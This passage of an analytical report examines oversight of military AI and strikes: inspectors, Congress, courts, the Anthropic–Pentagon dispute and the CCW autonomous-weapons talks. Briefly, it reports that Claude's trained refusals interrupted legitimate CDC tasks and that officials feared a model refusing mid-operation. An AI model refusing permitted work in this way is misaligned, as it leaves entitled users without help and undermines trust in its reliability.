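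The reporters correctly identified what the military had misjudged, without access to the drone video or the intelligence. Analysts couldn't distinguish water from explosives in aerial video, and eight hours of it only gave them more of the same ambiguous evidence. The reporters resolved the question with footage from a camera on the ground and accounts from colleagues who knew what Ahmadi was carrying.

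The Pentagon then asked the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who had played no part in the strike, to review it. Said, who saw the classified material, reported in November that nobody had broken the law. He blamed errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, and recommended procedures to counter that bias. A child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

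The Times later sued for the military's records and obtained the drone video and part of Central Command's investigation. Analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within about three hours that it had killed at least three children. Central Command had publicly acknowledged reports of civilian casualties, but Milley still defended the strike three days after the analysts' assessment. The outside reporting changed the official account and helped bring about new rules, but it had no effect on anyone's career.

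Reporters could reach the courtyard in Kabul within hours, which is unusual. In 2017, The New York Times Magazine published Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal's investigation of less famous strikes. They visited bomb sites in three areas around Mosul, in Iraq, and compared what they found with the records of the US-led coalition. They found that about one strike in five had killed a civilian, whereas the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 of its strikes in Iraq. The three areas may have been worse than the rest of the country, but chance alone can't explain a thirtyfold gap, because in a sample of roughly 100 strikes it would seldom move the result by more than eight percentage points.

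### Civilian-harm offices and inspectors

The reports on Kabul and Iraq led Austin to order a plan to reduce civilian harm, which the Pentagon published in August 2022. It provided for specialists in the commands that carry out strikes, common rules for investigating reported deaths, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise planners. Congress wrote the centre into law that December.

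Such an office is only partly outside the chain of command. Its staff don't answer to the officer whose strike they are examining, and they can read classified files that a reporter can't. But they work for the defence secretary, who can remove them. In March 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth was moving to close both the centre and the policy office that ran the plan. Only Congress can abolish the centre, but the department can leave it without staff. After the strike on the school in Minab in 2026, former officials told reporters that most of the civilian-harm posts had gone. Nobody can tell whether a fully staffed programme would have caught the outdated entry, but its specialists were among the few people whose main job was to check what else was near a target.

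The Pentagon's inspector general has more independence on paper. The office can demand documents, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

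An inspectorate can also let a case stall. In March 2019 US aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, in Syria, during the last battle against Islamic State there. An Air Force lawyer, Dean Korsak, thought the strike might be a war crime and reported it to his superiors and then to the inspector general. He eventually wrote to the staff of a Senate committee. The New York Times made the case public in November 2021, more than two years after the strike. An Army general who reviewed the strike the following year found no violation of the laws of war but criticised the original investigation.

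Inspecting AI also takes technical skill. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that defence officials led the early work on rules for military AI with little help from scientists. They add that the researchers best able to judge how such systems behave are still largely missing from the discussion. Even an inspector with every log from a targeting program would need someone who could tell whether the program had begun to make more errors. Clearing outside experts to read the logs would help, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that classified work can stop researchers from publishing.

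### Congress and the courts

Congress has the strongest powers, because the armed forces can't spend money it hasn't granted. The defence act it passed in December 2025 held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Since 2018 the Pentagon has also had to send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, but the report depends on the military's own count, which Khan and Gopal found unreliable.

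The majority usually controls these powers. It can have a committee issue a subpoena, while the minority can only write letters, as Democrats did after the Minab strike. Members of the president's party seldom want to embarrass the president during a war, so congressional oversight is likely to be weakest when the armed forces are bombing most heavily.

American judges rarely examine military strikes. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the family of two Yemeni men killed by a drone in 2012, holding that courts may not second-guess such decisions. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but wrote that congressional oversight was "a joke" and asked who was left to check the power to order such strikes.

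Courts elsewhere sometimes go further. In 2022 a Dutch court held the Netherlands liable for bombing a compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state couldn't adequately show why its forces had treated the compound as a military target. Under a rule like that, a state would struggle to defend a strike on a house that software had recommended as a target if nobody had recorded the evidence behind the recommendation. Its armed forces would therefore have a reason to keep records.

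### Anthropic's two limits

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can also try to limit how they use it. The most important attempt so far led to a lawsuit between the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out at length the facts that neither side disputes.

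US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance under those terms, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. His memorandum for the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful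 military applications.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Two days later, Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

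On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for those that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to customers' use of Claude in their work for the department. The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February with Claude still part of the Maven targeting system.

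### The department's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued that elected officials should set limits on the armed forces. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes him as refusing to let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a company's board. If Anthropic may forbid autonomous weapons, another supplier could forbid missile defence because its founder is a pacifist, or give one ally better terms than another. Michael told DefenseScoop that the department wanted guardrails, but ones suited to military work.

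Fortune (2026) reports that he was also alarmed by the possibility of a refusal in the middle of a fight, because Claude was until recently the only AI model cleared for classified work. According to Michael's sworn declaration, Anthropic's leaders indicated at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander facing a drone swarm can't wait for a phone call. Later an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but a customer could reasonably wonder whether it would object the next time.

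Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides mostly disagreed about who should have the authority to rule those uses out.

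### The company's case

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them and could endanger soldiers and civilians. He offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, and says it did not accept. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good grounds to refuse to sell it for uses it wasn't built for.

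Amodei's objection to surveillance was political. US agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't kept up with the technology, so a promise to stay within the law offers little protection. This is a serious point, but updating the law is usually Congress's job, and Anthropic wanted to act before Congress did.

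Anthropic denied wanting any role in operations. Amodei wrote that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security.

The court record supports Anthropic on whether it has a veto. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The company's two limits were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and these refusals can interrupt a task. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until the company and its partners resolved the problem.

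Much of the argument confused how the company trained the model with what the contract allowed. Michael's fear that the model would refuse in the middle of a fight was about its training, while the negotiations were about the contract. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would have changed the contract but not the model. The government's lawyers conceded something close to this when they told the court that the department, whatever its contractual rights, feared hidden changes to Claude.

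### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had misapplied that law, punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and denied the company a hearing beforehand.

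The evidence was awkward for the government. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the decision listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Rita Lin confirmed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but said it couldn't use a law against saboteurs to make an example of a critic.

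The other law, from 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges pressed Anthropic's lawyer hard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

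Those two judges formed the majority on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the department was unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI.

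Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to deliberate subversion or deceit. She warned that a broader reading could let the government brand any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, and that the court found the company's control over training and possible updates sufficient.

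The majority's literal reading is possible, but it is too broad. Every company that trains an AI model determines what the model will and won't do, so this reading would let the department exclude any of them it chose. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the public will hear less from the people who know the software best.

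Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it.

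### Google and OpenAI

Google had faced a similar choice in 2018, when thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Project Maven, the drone-video programme behind today's Maven system. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but Maven continued without the company.

Google has since moved the other way. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons from its principles. That December its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil. The 2018 protest succeeded partly because the contract was small and Google could easily do without it. By 2025 military AI was a large market, and Google's rivals were already in it.

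OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped the general ban but still prohibited harm to others. It announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. The contract permits all lawful purposes, but bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This is weaker than Anthropic's limit because the Pentagon writes its own policy, which requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause therefore forbids little that the department hasn't already forbidden itself, and will forbid less if the department loosens its policy.

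OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording on the surveillance of Americans. Its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in protest. Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, and later apologised for its tone.

Employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting their competitor in the Washington case. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed in support too. Such support makes a refusal somewhat harder to dismiss as one company's self-interest, but it didn't persuade the court, and Google and OpenAI went on selling to the Pentagon.

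### Is a supplier's refusal oversight?

The department's worry about dependence on suppliers has a name in recent research. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over an AI-supported decision. It has six parts:

- what kinds of output may inform which actions
- which program handles which task
- which version of a model is in use, and when it changes
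- when the system refuses a request or passes it to a person
- the records of what happened
- final approval of any action

A supplier can weaken this authority without meaning harm, for instance by updating a model in a way that changes its errors, or by threatening to withdraw the model. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, pulled out or failed certification. They propose keeping the limits, logs and approvals in software that the state owns, and treating each commercial model as a replaceable part.

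The paper is conceptual and promotes its authors' own design, parts of which they keep secret, but its advice is sensible. An army shouldn't discover mid-battle that a company has changed what its software will do. Decision sovereignty protects the state from its suppliers, but it doesn't protect civilians from the state. An army could own all six parts and still give each officer 20 seconds per target, or set its refusal rules so loosely that nothing was ever refused.

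Replaceable models also make refusals weaker. Suppose that k companies make a good enough model, and that each would refuse a certain use with probability p, independently of the others. The department is blocked only if all of them refuse, which happens with probability

p^k

If four companies each independently refuse half the time, the chance that all four refuse is one in 16. The real chance is probably lower, because a company that sees a rival lose its contracts has more reason to agree. Refusal mostly causes delay and expense. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude, and Project Maven continued after Google left.

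Refusal can also be very costly. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who defends the company, discusses the charge that it was naive because a state will crush anyone who sets conditions on something as powerful as AI. That hasn't happened to Anthropic so far, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A small maker of drone software would not recover so easily from losing its only large customer. So mostly the richest suppliers can afford to refuse, and they also have the most other business to protect.

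Anthropic's refusal was closer to a condition of sale than to oversight. An overseer has to be able to find out what happened, and a supplier like Anthropic can't. It could not have known whether an officer used Claude to rank an empty warehouse or a school. Its two limits also didn't cover that case, since they concerned weapons that select and attack with no human involved, and a person approved the strikes that Maven recommended. The limits did nothing to prevent hurried approval.

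Conditions of sale can still do some good. A supplier knows more than anyone about how its model fails, and when it refuses a use on technical grounds, it tells the buyer, and the public if the dispute becomes known, that the product isn't fit for that purpose. It needs no electoral mandate to do this, just as a tyre maker needs none to state a maximum speed. A refusal on political grounds, such as the one about surveillance, has a weaker claim to authority, because citizens who disagree with it can't do much about it. It is best understood as a protest that gives voters and legislators a chance to take up the question. Anthropic's lawsuit probably did more to give them that chance than the refusal did, since it forced the government to file the emails and the four-page memorandum.

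The department's democratic argument is right in principle, but it depends on elected bodies being able to see what the armed forces do. The claim that an accountable government decides becomes less convincing if an administration dismisses the inspector general, cuts the civilian-harm staff and withholds the Minab report. That is a reason to repair official oversight, not to give the decision to a company, though suppliers could help. Congress could require every company that sells AI for targeting to give its test results and a list of known failures to the inspector general and the armed services committees, and could protect companies that do so from retaliation. The Pentagon would still decide whether to buy and use the software, but the people with the power to question that decision would have the supplier's information about how it performs and fails.

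## What states have agreed about human control

Inspectors, courts and reporters can hold their own country's armed forces to account, but they can do little about an enemy's. A government that limits its own weapons wants some assurance that others will do the same, which requires an international agreement. Diplomats have discussed an agreement on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By December 2026 they had agreed on a description of these weapons and a non-binding account of the human role in using them, and had given themselves two more years to reach a firmer agreement.

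### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention is mostly a framework, and the rules are in five protocols that cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Autonomous weapons have no protocol of their own (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

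The convention's 128 parties meet every year and hold a review conference every five. They leave detailed drafting to groups of experts. Since 2017 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE) has handled this subject. Despite the name, most of its members are diplomats, who bring military officers and lawyers with them.

All these bodies work by consensus, meaning they take a decision only if no participating state objects. This is a practice that the convention doesn't mention. A state that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent. But a single state can hold up a new rule at any stage, by objecting to a group's mandate, a meeting's agenda, a sentence in a report or a finished protocol. Work then stops until somebody finds wording that the objector will accept.

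The CCW parties last banned a weapon in 1995, when they outlawed blinding lasers. In 2003 they added a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions. They could not agree to ban cluster munitions, so the governments that wanted a ban wrote a separate treaty in 2008. Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested in September 2026 that states consider this. But a majority might not be able to adopt the protocol, because the conference would have to adopt it the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus.

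In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for anything from a treaty to a joint statement, so the group could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft, known as the "rolling text", as the talks went on.

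### The rolling text of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, opens with a warning that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, so the description covers the brigade's drone over the valley, even though an officer told it to look for rocket launchers. It does not cover Lavender and Maven, because a person approves the strikes they recommend. The draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only among people who use autonomous weapons, which leaves out the officer with the truck on the screen.

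The December text states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It doesn't use the word "meaningful". In den Bosch had already asked delegations what "context-appropriate" meant and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, whether it allowed people to exercise control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the weapon selects its target. The text doesn't specify, so governments that want a person watching each attack and governments that would send a weapon to hunt radars for nine hours without a radio link could both accept the phrase.

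Five measures that states "should" take give the phrase most of its content:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning in the field.
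- Its users can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

An officer who followed these measures would draw the drone's search area on a map, cap the number of attacks and set a timer to end the flight. If the drone was limited to targets within 100 metres of the road, it couldn't on its own strike a launcher 150 metres from the road. Since the fifth measure mentions only objects, it would apparently keep the drone from targeting soldiers.

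The measures are still weaker than the standard Roff and Moyes proposed in 2016, which required a human decision for each attack. The second limits the number of engagements but allows more than one. A drone with no radio link satisfies the fourth if it has a timer, even though nobody could recall it after a ceasefire.

The December text also contains prohibitions, which mostly restate existing law. The most useful one bars the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Other provisions cover legal reviews, realistic testing, training and incident investigations.

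### What the drafters took out

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but objected that it no longer limited targets to military objects. The ICRC wanted the limit restored in a stricter form that would allow only objectives that are military by nature. It gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A weapon still looking for the bus in the afternoon would kill its civilian passengers, whereas a tank stays a lawful target all day. The draft also had no ban on weapons that target people, the ICRC's other demand.

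The July draft required such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of these four words appears in the December text. Roff and Moyes had asked for much the same qualities, except traceability, which is whether investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The GGE met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. On the second-to-last day, In den Bosch presented a revised draft and explained his changes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that can't comply with the laws of war because he had no verb that all delegations would accept. Some rejected "shall" because it belongs in treaties, and others would have seen "should" as weakening existing duties.

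Several delegations said they could go no further than this draft. The Swiss delegate called it the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil's said that further dilution would be untenable. The group nevertheless weakened it over the next day and a half. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed important deletions and partly fundamental changes at the last minute. On Friday evening In den Bosch asked the meeting to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a session as still on its last day after midnight. The UN therefore dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch puts it in the early hours of 5 September.

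Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. Its list of losses, together with those that delegations named afterwards, fairly shows what happened to the December text.

| Provision | December 2025 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | Included | Missing from the July draft |
| No making or transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law | Included | In den Bosch removed it on 3 September |
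| Due regard for ethics | Included | Missing from the adopted report |
| Rules for design and development as well as use | Included | Missing from the adopted report |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | France named it among the missing elements |
| No weapon may significantly change its own mission parameters | Included | France named it among the missing elements |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | In the July draft, missing from the adopted report |

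Brazil's delegate said that reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in all the earlier versions of the rolling text, but the December version did not include them. They were added late and then removed from the final version. Their removal still matters. The ICRC had treated them as the practical content of the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, because they describe what a user would have to know to anticipate those effects. Brazil said that the final version also fell short on the ban itself.

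Some delegations objected during the last week that parts of the draft used terms with no agreed meaning in the laws of war. Nobody asks whether an artillery shell is explainable, and a government may fear that a new term like this will one day be used to call its weapons illegal. But unlike a shell, some weapons choose their own targets, and people need to understand those weapons before they can set sensible limits for them.

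The reference to international law also became narrower. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report covers only international humanitarian law. Brazil's delegate and In den Bosch described its scope as the "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly wider. Under either description, the report does not cover police use of autonomous weapons.

### Four readings of the adopted report

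Delegates dropped the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" when they described the human role in the adopted report. The American, Brazilian and Turkish delegates all referred to "control and human judgment". In that phrase "human" modifies only "judgment", so a determined lawyer could argue that the control may be technical. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". This would settle In den Bosch's earlier question in favour of the states that want control before launch to be enough, at least for some weapons.

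The definition fared better. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained hours before the adoption how the group understood it. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what it was designed for or its main function, so a state can't exempt a weapon by calling it a surveillance drone. A Patriot battery would apparently count even in manual mode, whereas Blanchard and Bruun would classify it by how its crew is using it.

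In den Bosch also explained the definition's exclusion for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". It applies when the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves, but not when the weapon makes its own choice within a class of targets. So missiles that divide up a line of tanks chosen by a person fall outside the definition, while a missile that searches a defined area for any tank falls inside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew the same distinction. However, this explanation is part of a chairman's statement, and Colombia had to ask that future work take it into account.

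Turkey's delegate then said for the record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Turkey reads each "must" in the report as a reminder of whatever duties each state already has. Turkey hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, so on this view the paragraph on legal reviews requires less of Turkey than of a party such as Germany. The delegate added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. No other delegation asked for the floor to dispute any of this.

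Russia gave its view the following week, at a meeting to prepare the review conference (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said its specific forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

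In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result", but he told the same meeting that it was nobody's preferred text and that every delegation had made difficult concessions. He said the work would continue from a stronger position than ever before. The American delegate also praised the outcome, noting that an agreed description of these weapons had "long eluded us". The German delegate thought it was excellent, given the many ways the talks could have collapsed.

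Their case is good on the definition, because governments will now find it much harder to avoid the subject by defining autonomous weapons as machines that don't exist yet. The agreement on human control is weaker. If Turkey is right, the paragraphs add nothing to the laws of war, which don't explicitly require human control. If Russia is right, each army decides what "control" means. A Russian commander who sent a drone towards a city could say that choosing the city counted as control, and nothing in the adopted report clearly contradicts this.

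Panama, Mexico and Cuba regretted the deletions but still wanted to negotiate from the text. Human Rights Watch agreed, and counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW. That is 55 percent of its parties, but the CCW does not decide by majority vote.

### Declarations and votes outside the CCW

While the GGE was working, governments also made legally non-binding promises outside it. SIPRI describes the Summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) as one of three parallel tracks running since 2023. The REAIM declarations cover military AI in general, so unlike the GGE's text, they can apply to software that recommends targets.

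Support for the declarations from international summits on military AI has fallen. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023, and China endorsed its declaration. More than 60 countries signed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second, in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and the United States and China did not. Attendees told reporters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint documents (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The third document was also supposed to put the ideas of the first two into practice, which may have made it harder for countries to sign.

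The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Those states say they will review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch systems off. These are sensible practices, but the declaration has no mechanism for checking that states follow them. China and Russia have not endorsed it. An early version said humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the US government removed that sentence before inviting other states to endorse the final version.

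In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of launch decisions, so their votes don't prove that they want machines to launch missiles. The resolution also linked its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers rarely vote for.

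A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5 on the same day, with five abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties in 2025 to finish their elements on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, in which all UN members sit, went further and called for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states voted in favour, while the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, described China's position as deliberately ambiguous, because it favours a binding instrument "when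 conditions have matured".

The result shows how isolated the opponents are, but voting for a resolution commits a state to little. Only 76 states, fewer than half the number that voted in favour, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. The vote also did not reduce the power that the two main objectors, Russia and the United States, had in Geneva three weeks later.

### The Seventh Review Conference

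The parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. Campaigners and the ICRC wanted a treaty within a year. The US government had suggested in October that states spend five years on a non-binding instrument.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first morning because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that six hours later the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, was still trying to resolve the dispute. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. Delegates spent much of the week in closed meetings,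 where governments that didn't want to object publicly could do so in private.

The dispute then turned to a few words. Magnus Løvold, who works for a campaigning group that wants a treaty, followed the drafts and describes their sequence in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, with the support of a clear majority |
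| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
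| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, and the Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By then the delegates had moved to a smaller, cramped room upstairs because technicians were preparing the main assembly hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. At one point, 15 delegates held whispered talks on a staircase, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which carries an Agence France-Presse report. The delegates finished shortly before five in the morning.

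Thoni confirmed that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates its replacement as "develop"). The verb matters less than what the mandate asks delegates to produce. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding treaty five years later. The new mandate on autonomous weapons refers only to an "instrument", so delegates can spend two years drafting one without knowing whether it will be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

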